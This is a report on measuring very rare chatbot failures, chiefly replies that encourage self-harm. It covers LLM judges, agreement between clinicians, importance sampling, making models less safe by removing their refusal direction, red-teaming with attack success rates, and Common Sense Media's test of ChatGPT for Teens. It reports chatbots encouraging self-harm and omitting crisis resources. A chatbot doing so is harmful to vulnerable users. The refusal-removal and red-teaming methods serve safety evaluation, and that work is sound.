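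Suppose a tester splits the 5 percent risk equally between the miss rate and the failure rate. If the grader caught all 300 known failures, and reviewers rejected every flag it raised on about 373,000 new replies, the tester could support a failure rate below 1 in 100,000. At a specificity of 99.9 percent, reviewers would read about 370 flagged replies instead of all 373,000.

But the calculation requires the known failures to be a random sample of this chatbot's own failures, and a chatbot that fails once in 100,000 replies produces very few to collect. Testers would have to take examples from older models or write them themselves, and those are likely to be blatant. A newer model's failures may be subtler, perhaps a warm reply that gradually comes to agree that the user's family would be better off without them. If the judge catches 99 percent of the blatant failures but only 40 percent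 of the subtle ones, the real bound is 7.5/*n*, and testers could not tell this from the test results.

A judge's accuracy can vary with the model it grades. In one of Fiedler's tests, a judge had a *J* of 0.38 on one model's biology answers and 0.09 on another's. Fiedler also found a case in which applying one model's calibration to both reversed the result, so that the better model appeared, with high confidence, to be worse. Lee and colleagues show that a calibration can carry over to new material if the judge's errors depend only on whether a reply is truly good or bad. A judge that misses some models' failures more often than others' does not meet that condition.

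Running the same judge again doesn't help much, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. Using several different models as judges and reviewing every reply that any of them flags should catch more harmful replies, but they may all miss the same subtle one.

Reviewers also need to grade replies without seeing the judge's verdict. The study of recommended items showed its human graders the model's verdict, and acknowledges that this biases their answers towards it. A better design mixes flagged and unflagged replies and doesn't tell reviewers which is which.

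### Combining many model grades with few human ones

Newer statistical methods use human grades for accuracy and model grades for volume. The best known is prediction-powered inference. People grade a small random sample, the model grades both that sample and a much larger one, and the estimate is

*θ* = (human failure rate in the small sample) + *λ* × (model's flag rate in the large sample − its flag rate in the small one).

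If the small sample contains unusually few bad replies, the judge model probably flagged unusually few there too, and the second term makes up for this. The weight *λ* reflects how well the judge's grades track the human ones. If the judge is useless, *λ* falls to about zero, leaving only the human result. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares such methods with the older Rogan-Gladen correction and shows that they make better use of the same labels. In Fiedler's simulations, they were also steadier when the judge was poor.

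Methods that combine model and human grades stop working when the human sample contains no failures. If people grade 3,000 replies and find all of them acceptable, the data show no relationship between the model's flags and real failures. The best-fitting *λ* is then zero, and the estimate and the standard formula's margin of error are both zero too. The correct upper limit is still the one the rule of three gives for the human grades, 1 in 1,000.

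A tester might add known failures to the human sample to avoid this. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered estimates can become biased when the human sample and the test come from different distributions, and a sample with added failures is an extreme case. The Rogan-Gladen correction can handle such a sample, but the tester would have to know the grader's specificity with impossible precision. None of these methods was designed for events this rare. In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 human labels narrow the interval to 10 percentage points, which is 10,000 times the limit of 1 in 100,000.

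### How far experts agree

All of this assumes the human grade is correct. For its October 2025 report, OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 replies involving serious mental health situations. The clinicians agreed with each other on whether a reply was desirable 71 to 77 percent of the time. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. If two clinicians each called 20 percent of replies undesirable at random, they would agree on about 68 percent of them.

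Researchers therefore often report Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, by Bentley, Belli and colleagues, reports alpha for VERA-MH, an automated test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk. Spring Health, a US mental health company, developed the test and employs most of the research team. The researchers wrote 10 profiles of simulated users and had three language models play each one with each of three chatbots, producing 90 conversations. Six licensed clinicians graded the conversations, three to each, without knowing which chatbot they were reading. They rated five aspects of each conversation, such as whether the chatbot asked about suicidal thoughts and whether it guided the user to human help. The possible ratings were best practice, suboptimal, high potential for harm, and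 not relevant.

The clinicians' agreement (alpha) was 0.77, above the 0.70 minimum the researchers had set for reliability. All three gave the same rating in 75 percent of cases. When two clinicians disagreed, the most common split was also the most extreme, with one choosing "best practice" and the other "high potential for harm."

Four model judges then graded the same conversations, and their alphas against the clinicians' majority view ranged from 0.77 to 0.82. A majority of three clinicians is steadier than any one of them, so these alphas don't show that the judges grade better than a clinician. The majority view included 106 ratings of high potential for harm, and the judges matched between 77 and 85 percent of them. GPT-4o, the judge that the researchers used for their main results, also gave this rating in 53 of the 868 cases where an individual clinician had chosen best practice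 or suboptimal. That false-alarm rate of about 6 percent would produce some 60,000 false flags in a million such cases. GPT-4o's alpha was 0.92 on conversations with GPT-4o itself but 0.71 on those with Gemini 3, although each figure rests on only 30 conversations.

Clinicians agreed far less in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026). Three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies on eight five-point scales, after a 90-minute session to align their standards. Their intraclass correlations, another measure of reliability, were between 0.09 and 0.30, and anything below 0.40 counts as poor. Replies about suicide and self-harm were among those they disagreed on most. Their differences were also consistent. When rating whether replies made the chatbot's limits clear, one psychiatrist gave 92 percent of them a 2 because they did not explicitly remind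 the user that an AI wrote them. Another thought suggesting professional help was enough.

The gap in agreement between the two studies probably has a lot to do with their questions. Jafari and colleagues asked psychiatrists, chosen for their different outlooks, for overall impressions of qualities such as empathy. The VERA-MH clinicians worked for one company, filled in a form of narrow items, and received feedback after every 30 conversations. In the current version of VERA-MH, the judge answers up to 35 questions one at a time, most of them yes or no, with the most serious first in each category. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) report in *VERA-MH* that this structure made both clinicians and models more consistent. "Does this reply encourage suicide?" is also a narrow question, so agreement on it may well be higher than on empathy, but neither study measured it separately.

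High agreement can also come from easy cases. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of how chatbots talk to adolescents about mental health, had ten clinicians check its model judges. The better judge matched the clinicians' majority on 91 percent of items, but most of those items only concerned whether a criterion applied. On the 58 where one did apply, the alpha was 0.66. If a chatbot fails once in 100,000 replies, a judge that passes every reply would agree with clinicians 99.999 percent of the time, but its sensitivity would be zero.

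In September 2026, OpenAI released MentalHealthBench, a public test that drew on more than 80 licensed experts. DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), an automatically generated news brief, reports that the test has 1,215 synthetic conversations and 5,262 weighted grading criteria, or about four per conversation. Measuring how often a chatbot encourages self-harm would require the grades on the relevant criteria alone, because a weighted total, like the DistressBench score, is not a failure rate.

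### Strict and lenient definitions

Disagreement between graders that hardly affects an average score can decide whether a chatbot meets a limit of 1 failure in 100,000 replies. Suppose 1 reply in 1,000 is borderline, so that a strict clinician would call it encouragement and a lenient one would call it clumsy empathy. A test of 300,000 replies then contains about 300 borderline replies. The lenient clinician may find no failures and support the claim, while the strict one reports a rate 100 times the limit. A larger sample would not reduce this difference, because about 1 reply in 1,000 would still be borderline.

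Reviewers' mistakes also matter, even after a model has selected which replies they check. If a reviewer wrongly confirms 5 percent of the 1,000 false flags in the earlier example, that adds 50 false failures to the 8 real ones. Requiring two of three reviewers to agree would cut the 50 to about 7, if their mistakes were independent. With so few real failures, the tester can't rely on voting alone for the count, and should publish the votes and a description of every disputed reply.

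The VERA-MH study shows how much a rate can depend on what counts as a failure. The clinicians judged the potential for harm to be high in 322 of their 1,350 ratings, or 24 percent. In 144 of those, the reason was that the chatbot had not checked whether the user was suicidal or in danger. Ten concerned information about methods. The reason closest to encouragement was that the chatbot had validated the user's feelings so strongly that it might reinforce harm. One clinician gave that reason, in one rating. If one clinician's judgment is enough, the 90 conversations contained one such failure and the upper bound is about 5 percent of conversations, but if two must agree, there were none and the upper bound is about 3 percent.

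## How can a rate too small to observe be estimated?

To support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 replies to relevant messages with no failures. Only about 0.05 percent of messages are relevant, so a tester who samples ordinary traffic at random would need about 600 million messages. Estimating the rate takes even more tests than showing that it is below a limit. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of a tenth of that rate takes about 10 million random tests. If each test needs a relevant message, that means 20 billion messages of traffic.

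A large company has enough traffic to supply 600 million messages. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day, so 600 million would arrive in about six hours. Picking out the relevant ones is difficult. If a detector misses indirect hints at suicide, the test leaves out the replies to them, and those replies may be the most likely to fail. Outside testers usually can't see the traffic at all.

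### Sampling by group

Stratified sampling divides the population into groups, called strata, and tests each one separately. If group *h* makes up a share *W*ₕ of relevant messages, and *k*ₕ of the *n*ₕ tests in that group fail, the estimated failure rate is

*θ* = Σ *W*ₕ × *k*ₕ/*n*ₕ.

The formula multiplies each group's result by its share of real conversations, so testing a dangerous group heavily doesn't exaggerate the overall rate. DistressBench already groups its conversations by kind of crisis. Its results could be turned into a rate for real users only if we also knew how common each kind is and the test conversations were typical of their kind.

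The variance of the estimate (its standard error squared) is Σ *W*ₕ² *r*ₕ(1 − *r*ₕ)/*n*ₕ, where *r*ₕ is the group's true failure rate. For a fixed total number of tests, the variance is smallest when *n*ₕ is proportional to *W*ₕ√(*r*ₕ(1 − *r*ₕ)). This can mean running more tests on the safer group. Suppose 1 percent of relevant messages fail 1 time in 1,000 and the other 99 percent fail 1 time in a million. The safer messages cause only 9 percent of the failures but should get about three quarters of the tests. If they never failed, they would get none. Testers don't know these rates beforehand, so they have to guess or run a small pilot test.

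### Importance sampling

Importance sampling changes how likely the tester is to draw each individual message, and then corrects for the change with a weight. Let *p*(*x*) be the chance that a relevant message picked at random from real use is *x*, and *q*(*x*) the chance of drawing it in the test. After *n* draws from *q*, the estimate is

*θ* = (1/*n*) Σ *f*(*x*ᵢ) × *p*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ),

where *f* is 1 if the reply is a failure and 0 if it is acceptable. If the tester draws a message 50 times as often as it occurs in real use, a failure on it counts for only 1/50. The estimate is right on average because the *q*(*x*) in the weight cancels the chance of drawing the message. This only works if *q*(*x*) is above zero for every message that can lead to a failure.

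If each message always gives the same result, the variance is [Σ *p*(*x*)² *f*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) − *θ*²]/*n*. It becomes very large when some failing message is fairly common in real use but rare in the test. The ideal test would draw only failing messages, in proportion to how often they occur in real use. Every weight would then equal the true rate and the variance would be zero, but the tester would need to know the true rate already to build that test.

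Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance into two parts that testers can think about separately:

variance = (*θ*²/*n*) × [(1 − *s*)/*s* + *D*/*s*].

Here *s* is the share of test draws that are failures, and *D* measures how far the mix of failures in the test differs from the real mix. If half the draws are failures and the mix matches the real one exactly, 1,000 draws give a standard error of about 3 percent of the rate. For a rate of 1 in 100,000, random sampling would need about 100 million draws to be as precise. But a test that produces many failures of one easily found kind has a large *D*, and may be less precise than random sampling.

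### A worked example

Suppose one hard kind of message makes up 1 percent of relevant messages, and the chatbot fails on 1 in 1,000 of these and never on the rest. Its true failure rate across all relevant messages is then 1 in 100,000. A random sample of 10,000 relevant messages would include about 100 hard ones and have a 90 percent chance of showing no failures.

Suppose the tester draws the hard kind half the time. The 10,000 tests then include about 5,000 hard messages and about 5 failures. Each failure has a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, so the estimate is 5 × 0.02/10,000, which is 1 in 100,000. The number of failures varies by chance by about 2.2, so the standard error is about 45 percent of the rate. A random sample would need 500,000 relevant messages for the same precision.

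An estimate can also miss a kind of message that nobody thought to include, such as one that switches between two languages. Such messages might make up only 0.1 percent of relevant messages, but the chatbot might fail on 5 percent of them.

| Kind of message | Share of relevant messages | Failure rate | Tests | Expected failures in the test | Contribution to the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
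| Ordinary | 98.9% | 0 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 5,000 | 5 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Left out | 0.1% | 1 in 20 | 0 | 0 | 5 in 100,000 |

The true rate is now 6 in 100,000, six times the estimate, but the tester can't tell from the data. The tester sees the same five failures, gives them the same weights and calculates the same standard error. More tests of the same kind would reduce the standard error without correcting the estimate.

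A sensible precaution is to draw the other half of the test at random from everything outside the hard kind. Those 5,000 messages would include about 5 of the omitted kind, and the estimate would be right on average. In any single test, however, there is a 78 percent chance that none of the 5 fails and the estimate stays at about 1 in 100,000. If one does fail, its weight of 1.98 raises the estimate to about 1 in 4,800. Kim and colleagues also mix in draws from the original distribution to limit the weights. If a tenth of the draws come from real use, no weight can exceed 10.

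The estimate of 1 in 100,000 also assumes that the chatbot never fails on ordinary messages, and the test provides little evidence for that. By the rule of three, 5,000 clean replies are compatible with a failure rate as high as 1 in 1,700 on those messages, which are nearly all of the total. Lowering that bound to 1 in 100,000 takes almost 300,000 clean replies to ordinary messages, as many as a random sample would need. Importance sampling greatly reduces the number of replies needed to measure failures where testers know to look, but not the number needed to rule out failures everywhere else. A company could argue on other grounds that ordinary messages are safe, but its claim would then depend mainly on that argument.

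### Weights for ordinary language

Kim and colleagues could calculate exact weights because they defined the distribution themselves. They took school math problems, replaced the names and numbers with blanks, and filled the blanks at random, which gave about 100,000 versions of each problem. The failures were concentrated in certain versions. In one problem, 82 percent of the errors by OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b came when a particular fraction was 2/7. The researchers tested some versions, noted which values appeared in the failures, and drew those values more often in the next round. In the best case, this method needed 156 times fewer runs than random sampling for the same precision.

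This is good evidence that failures can cluster, at least in arithmetic, but the failure rates were mostly between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. The researchers left out combinations of model and problem with too few failures to study. If the first rounds contain no failures, the method cannot adjust its sampling.

Most long messages from people in distress are unique, so nobody can find *p*(*x*) by counting how often each one occurs. A company can instead estimate what share of messages each kind makes up, by having people or a model label a random sample of real ones. An error in a share makes the estimated rate wrong too. If the hard kind in the example is really 2 percent of relevant messages, the true rate is twice the estimate. The test messages also have to resemble the real messages of their kind, and messages written by clinicians or researchers may not.

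A tester could instead define the population as the messages a separate language model generates, because the tester can then calculate the probability of each message. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), suggests this for future work. The resulting rate would apply to the generated messages, and to real users only as far as the model imitates them, including the unusual ones.

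*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) builds an artificial distribution of prompts. The researchers turn random numbers into strings of tokens (words or pieces of words), using another language model's representation of its vocabulary. They then search for extreme behavior in stages. If they keep the tenth of the prompts that draw the most extreme replies, generate variations on those, and repeat this twice more, the remaining prompts represent about 1 in 1,000 of the original distribution. The method needs only a model's replies, so it also works on closed models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, sometimes with as few as 200 tests.

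Eshra and colleagues used the method to study overlong and repetitive replies, because a computer can score how long or repetitive a reply is. The estimated rates varied substantially with the prompt distribution, and the researchers caution that they are not estimates of how common such replies are in deployment. Using the method for encouragement of self-harm would require a similar score that shows how close a reply comes to encouraging it.

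### Rare messages and rare replies

A failure can be rare because few messages trigger it, or because each message triggers it only occasionally. If *p*(*x*) is the chance that a user sends message *x*, and *r*(*x*) is the chance that the reply is a failure, the overall rate is Σ *p*(*x*)*r*(*x*). A chatbot that always fails on 1 message in 100,000 has the same overall rate as one that fails once in 100,000 replies to every message. Testers would learn nothing new by sending the first chatbot the same message again, but they could measure the second chatbot's rate by sending a single message enough times.

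Weights are much easier to obtain for replies than for messages. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a reply gives the exact probability of the whole reply. Anyone with access to those probabilities can draw replies from an altered version of the model and calculate the weights. However, small differences between the two models compound over a long reply. If the original model gives each of 200 tokens a probability 5 percent higher than the altered one does, the weight is about 17,000.

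Knowing *r*(*x*) precisely does not reduce the number of different messages a tester needs. Even if *r*(*x*) were almost zero for all of 3,000 randomly chosen messages, the upper bound on the overall rate would still be about 1 in 1,000, the same as when a tester sends each message many times.

### Searching for the rare message

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied failures that only a small fraction of messages trigger. They used three tiny language models, with one, two and four layers, and made each always choose its most likely next token. They tested methods for estimating how often a random input would make the model choose a particular target token. They selected targets with true rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, which they had measured with about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each estimation method could run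 the model only about 65,000 times, too few for random sampling to find most of the targets even once.

Two of the methods used importance sampling. They favored inputs that raised the model's score for the target token, then reweighted the results to match the original distribution. One method treated each position in the input separately. The other changed an input step by step, which let it make use of combinations of tokens, and it did better on the larger models.

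Wu and Hilton compared these with activation extrapolation, which doesn't need to find any failures. It runs the model on ordinary inputs and records the activations, which are the numbers the model computes on the way to an output. It then fits a distribution to the activations and calculates how often that distribution would produce the target output. Their better version splits each set of activations into two parts and assumes the parts are independent. Every first part can then be combined with every second part, so 65,000 real samples yield about 4 billion artificial ones.

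Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation overall, and both beat random sampling. ARC still sees a use for extrapolation when finding a failure is practically impossible. Its example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. No one can feasibly find an input that produces a given code, but treating the output as random makes it easy to estimate the chance of getting that code.

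The ranking depends partly on how the researchers scored the estimates. Many estimates were exactly zero, which the scoring formula could not handle, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's results using the known true rates. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that nobody would have those rates in practice. They report that importance sampling often finds no triggering input for the rarest targets, while extrapolation tends to overestimate. When estimating how often a chatbot encourages self-harm, an overestimate is the safer mistake, because an estimate of zero could mean either that the chatbot never does so or that the search missed the cases where it does.

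Neither paper tested these methods on conversations about self-harm. The inputs were strings of independently chosen tokens, such as random English words, and the "failure" was a single output token. The words of a real message are not independent, and whether a reply encourages self-harm depends on the meaning of the whole reply.

### Sampling from a less safe model

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate how often a model's replies to a fixed message are harmful. They compare the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests to find a direction associated with refusing, then partly remove that direction to make a less safe version of the model. They sample replies from this version, have a judge model grade them, and weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by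 its probability under the version that produced it. To keep the weights stable, they can blend the two models' predictions or switch back to the original model after the first few tokens.

One study tested five open models with 1 billion to about 14 billion parameters on 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public safety test. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave harmful replies to 1.6 percent of the requests. When it replied to each request 10,000 times with the usual randomness, 74 percent of the requests led to at least one harmful reply. A test with one reply per request would have missed most of these requests.

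Importance sampling matched the results of 10,000 ordinary replies using 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and could estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500. The comparison left out every request that had produced no harmful reply in 10,000 tries, so it provides little evidence of accuracy at rates of 1 in 100,000. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimate was 5 in a trillion, too low to check with any feasible number of ordinary replies. The estimate rose to 1.5 in 1,000 for the most dangerous of 25 harmless-looking rewordings. If risk changes that much with wording, knowing how common each kind of message is isn't enough to weight a test properly.

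Grading errors can also dominate the estimate from a small weighted sample. If the judge wrongly flags one reply with a weight of 1 in a sample of 1,000, the estimate rises by 1 in 1,000, which is 100 times the limit. People would need to check the flagged replies, which is manageable for a sample this small.

Angell and colleagues did not test conversations with people who might be suicidal. They measured sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), which resembles some forms of encouragement, but they used only 20 questions. Their method requires access to the model's internals, so the developer of a closed model would have to run it or give testers that access. They also studied only single messages. To apply the method to a whole conversation, testers would need a model of how the user responds to each reply.

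Liu and colleagues later compared the method with their own, with less favorable results. On three categories of StrongREJECT requests, its estimates for Llama-3.1-8B were off by 31, 44 and 129 percent. Harmful replies were fairly common in these tests, at between 0.25 and 4 percent, and sampling the same number of ordinary replies and counting the harmful ones would typically have given a closer estimate.

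Liu and colleagues' alternative draws every token from the original model. It generates many replies in parallel, pausing regularly to copy those that seem to be heading towards a failure and drop some of the others. It adjusts the replies' weights to compensate for the copying and dropping. On the same three categories, its errors were 14 to 26 percent.

They also tried both methods on a small story-writing model that produced a toxic story about once in 81,000 attempts, close to the limit of 1 in 100,000. Over 40 runs of about 14,000 samples each, the estimates from the best versions of their method averaged within 5 percent of the true rate. But single runs varied by about 1.6 times the true rate, compared with 2.4 times for ordinary random sampling and 3 times for the method from Angell and colleagues. At this rate, the best method was only about as precise as random sampling with twice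 as many samples.

Another of their experiments shows how leaving out a kind of message can distort an estimate. They aimed both methods at very toxic stories, then widened the definition to include milder ones and reused the same samples. The method from Angell and colleagues gave an estimate 58 percent too low because it had concentrated on the very toxic stories. A company could underestimate its chatbot's rate in the same way if it broadened its definition of encouragement after its test.

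Yang and colleagues worked with much rarer events. They altered the model's parameters to make the event more likely, guided by a related signal, so they needed no examples of the event. They tried more than 300 events on two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2. For particular tokens that appeared at rates between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as random sampling, counting the computation used for training.

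With 128 samples per estimate, 95 percent of GPT-2 estimates for events rarer than 1 in 10 million were typically within a factor of 16 of the true rate. That is impressive for so few samples, but if the limit were 1 in 100,000, an estimate that just met it could hide a true failure rate of 16 in 100,000. Yang and colleagues also warn that weights that look stable cannot prove that the sample covered every way the event can happen. They did not study conversations about self-harm.

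### Extrapolating from a less safe model

In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri estimate a rare failure rate without using weights. They start with Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, and a version of it whose tendency to refuse has been removed. By mixing the two models' scores for each next token, they create a series of models between the less safe version (*α* = 0) and the original (*α* = 1). They measure how often the mixed models comply with a harmful request at values of *α* where compliance is still fairly common. The logarithm of that rate falls roughly in a straight line as *α* increases, and they extend the line to *α* = 1 to estimate the original model's rate.

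For example, suppose a mixed model complies in 10 of 100 replies at *α* = 0.6 and in 1 of 100 at *α* = 0.7. The rate falls tenfold with each step of 0.1, so the line reaches 1 in 100,000 at *α* = 1. If 2 replies had complied at *α* = 0.7 instead of 1, the estimate would be about 1 in 6,300. More points make the line steadier, but a small error still grows as the line is extended. The line may also bend where nobody has measured it, for instance if safety training removed the common kinds of failure but left a rare one.

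Pernice and Aranguri took harmful requests that Qwen had refused 100 times out of 100, and tested whether their method could identify those Qwen would comply with at least once in 100,000 replies. The method matched random sampling while using up to 30 times fewer replies, and it outperformed importance sampling. Their score measures whether riskier requests get higher estimates, so a method could score well even if every estimate were ten times too low. The result is therefore more useful for deciding which requests to test further than for supporting a particular failure rate.

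The requests came from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and the post reports no test on conversations with people in crisis. Pernice and Aranguri suggest the method could also work on a whole evaluation, including one with several turns. Developers could try this on conversations about self-harm, because they often have versions of their models from before the final safety training. They would first have to check the straight line against failures that are common enough to count directly.

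### Lower bounds without sampling error

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, calculate a minimum failure rate for one message without sampling error. They treat all possible replies as a tree that branches at each token, and search the branches that seem most likely to turn harmful. When a branch turns harmful, they add its exact probability to a total. The true rate cannot be lower than this total, because any harmful replies they haven't found could only add to it.

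The bound still depends on the judge, and it assumes that a reply containing something harmful stays unacceptable whatever follows. This assumption works when the judge looks for forbidden words, as it did in the main experiments. It works less well for encouragement of self-harm, because a chatbot might repeat a user's despairing thought and then argue against it. A judge would have to wait until the meaning was clear before counting the branch.

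A lower bound on the failure rate could disprove the claim that a chatbot almost never encourages self-harm. If the chatbot failed at least 1 time in 500 on every message of a kind that makes up 1 percent of relevant messages, its overall failure rate would be at least 1 in 50,000. The bounds found so far are much lower. In the main experiments, on Phi-4 and a small Llama model, the bounds for individual prompts ranged from zero to about 1 in 1.7 million, and none of those prompts concerned self-harm.

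Supporting the claim requires an upper bound, which Nazeri and colleagues calculate with the ordinary Clopper-Pearson method. Their upper bounds in the same experiments were between 4 and 28 percent because they allowed only 1,000 tokens for each test, enough for roughly 11 to 95 replies. A larger budget would lower these bounds, but only as quickly as the rule of three allows.

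## What does a deliberate search for failures show?

Red-teaming is a deliberate search for inputs that make a chatbot fail. The red-teamer may be a clinician who plays a person in crisis, a security researcher, or another language model that writes thousands of messages and refines the ones that come closest to causing a failure. If any of them can repeatedly get the chatbot to encourage self-harm, the chatbot is capable of that failure, and an engineer needs no further proof to correct it. But the share of attempts that succeed, usually called the attack success rate, doesn't measure how often users encounter the failure, because red-teamers choose messages for their chance of causing one.

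### What an attack success rate measures

An attack success rate depends on the search as much as on the chatbot. Suppose a chatbot has a 1 percent chance of failing each time it replies to a particular message. A team that counts failures per reply will report a success rate of about 1 percent, but a team that sends the message 100 times and counts the attack as a success if any reply is a failure has a 63 percent chance of success. Kaur notes that the scoring rule, the sampling and the kind of attacker testers assume can also change the rate, even when the model stays the same.

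OpenAI made the self-harm conversations in its October 2025 test hard so that its models would still fail often enough for it to measure progress. In that test, 9 percent of GPT-5's replies fell short, but estimating a rate for real users from that figure would require knowing how common such hard conversations are. They would add about 9 undesired replies per 100,000 relevant messages if they accounted for 1 in 1,000 of those messages, and about 900 if they accounted for 1 in 10.

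Even an improvement on the same hard cases may not carry over to real use. Undesired replies about self-harm fell by 61 percent on OpenAI's hard cases, from 23 to 9 percent of the total, and by an estimated 65 percent in real traffic. Undesired replies to signs of psychosis or mania fell by 89 percent on the hard cases but by only 65 percent in real traffic. The way testers find hard cases can also favor the new model. If they collect conversations in which the old model failed, a new model with different weaknesses will do better on them even if it fails just as often overall.

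### Testing ChatGPT for Teens

In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of safeguards and settings for users aged 13 to 17. Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that rates technology for families, tested it through its Youth AI Safety Institute. The institute's report, *ChatGPT for Teens*, published in October, covers more than 4,000 prompts, about half sent before the launch and half after. The testers mostly used accounts with teenage ages and default settings, so they tested the app as well as the model behind it. According to the institute's *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, its testers play teenagers who range from curious to vulnerable to provocative, and often repeat a prompt because the replies vary.

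The test used 390 different prompts about mental health. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided beforehand that replies to 201 of them should include a crisis resource. After the launch, 74 percent of replies to those prompts mentioned a hotline, a specific professional or a general medical resource, compared with 77 percent before. The share that named a hotline fell from 33 to 23 percent. On prompts about suicide and self-harm, 88 percent of replies offered some resource both before and after the launch, below the institute's 95 percent threshold. The institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

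Sending the same prompts before and after the launch is a good way to detect a change. If each prompt got one reply in each period, the drop from 77 to 74 percent is about six replies, which could easily be chance. The drop in hotline mentions is about twice its standard error, so it is less likely to be chance. The institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September, so the new teen settings may not have caused either drop. The institute also did not calculate how well its graders agreed.

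These percentages can't show how often ChatGPT fails to refer real teenagers to help, because the testers chose the mix of prompts. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that its larger-scale data show an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18 during the same period. Both findings could be true, because the number of hotlines displayed could rise if more teenagers used ChatGPT or mentioned suicide, even if each such message were less likely to get one. To settle the question, OpenAI would have to publish the share of teenagers' relevant messages that received a hotline in reply before and after the launch.

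The institute also reports that ChatGPT "did not directly facilitate" suicide or self-harm, but elsewhere says it did not "generally" provide self-harm methods, so there may have been exceptions. Neither statement gives the number of replies that encouraged self-harm. Suppose the graders had checked one reply to each of the 201 prompts for encouragement and found none. Even if those prompts had been a random sample of teenagers' relevant messages, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1 in 68. With all 390 mental health prompts, it would be about 1 in 131.

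A search can prove that a safeguard fails only if the testers have set up the safeguard correctly. The institute's testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and no parent received an alert. OpenAI objected that alerts only start working about three hours after a parent and teenager link their accounts. The institute found that some of its accounts had passed that point. Those accounts are still evidence that alerts can fail to arrive, while the others show only the delay.

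### When a failed search is evidence

Suppose a red team looks for encouragement of self-harm and finds none. The chatbot may be safe, or the team may be bad at finding failures. Kaur weighs these explanations with two probabilities: *q*₁, the chance that the search succeeds against an unsafe model, and *q*₀, the chance that it succeeds against a safe one. The likelihood ratio for a failed search is

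(1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀).

If the search succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones, this ratio is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, when the search finds no failure. Someone who began with even odds that the model was unsafe would now put the chance at 10 percent. Kaur calculates that a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean replies to provide as much evidence about whether the failure rate is 1 in 1,000 or half that.

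If the search succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models but also 85 percent of safe ones, the ratio is 0.1/0.15, or 0.67. A search that finds nothing then lowers the chance that the model is unsafe only from 50 to 40 percent. The table shows how much different results should change the view of someone who starts with even odds. Kaur chose the success rates as illustrations and did not measure them for any real red team.

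| Success against unsafe and safe models | Chance that the model is unsafe after one failed search | After five failed searches | After one successful search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 10% | 0.002% | 90% |
| 90% and 85% | 40% | 12% | 51% |
| 90% and 90% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

All three searches have the same success rate against unsafe models, so a team that reports only that rate leaves out what determines the value of its result, which is the success rate against safe models. Five failed searches with rates of 90 and 85 percent provide slightly less evidence than one with rates of 90 and 10 percent.

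A long enough search will find a failure even in a safe chatbot, because one that meets the limit of 1 failure in 100,000 replies still fails sometimes. If an automated search collects 200,000 independent replies from a chatbot that fails once in 100,000, it has an 86 percent chance of finding at least one failure. Finding one would therefore hardly help to decide whether the failure rate is above the limit. A shorter search would better distinguish chatbots that meet the limit from those that far exceed it. In 1,000 replies, the same chatbot has only a 1 percent chance of failing at least once, while one that fails once in 1,000 replies has a 63 percent chance.

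### Testing the red team on a model known to be unsafe

The team has to try its search on an unsafe model to learn how often the search succeeds against one. Kaur calls this a positive control. Medical laboratories do the same when they run a virus test on a sample known to contain the virus. If the test misses the virus, a negative result on a patient's sample means little. According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build unsafe models for reference but almost never report how often their red teams succeed against them.

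It takes many searches to show that a search method has a high success rate. If a team tries ten times to find a known fault and succeeds every time, the 95 percent lower bound on its success rate is only 74 percent. Showing that the rate is at least 90 percent takes 29 successes out of 29. Suppose someone starts with even odds that a model is unsafe, and that searches succeed against safe models 10 percent of the time. After a failed search, the chance that the model is unsafe would be 22 percent if searches succeed against unsafe models 74 percent of the time, and 10 percent if they succeed 90 percent of the time.

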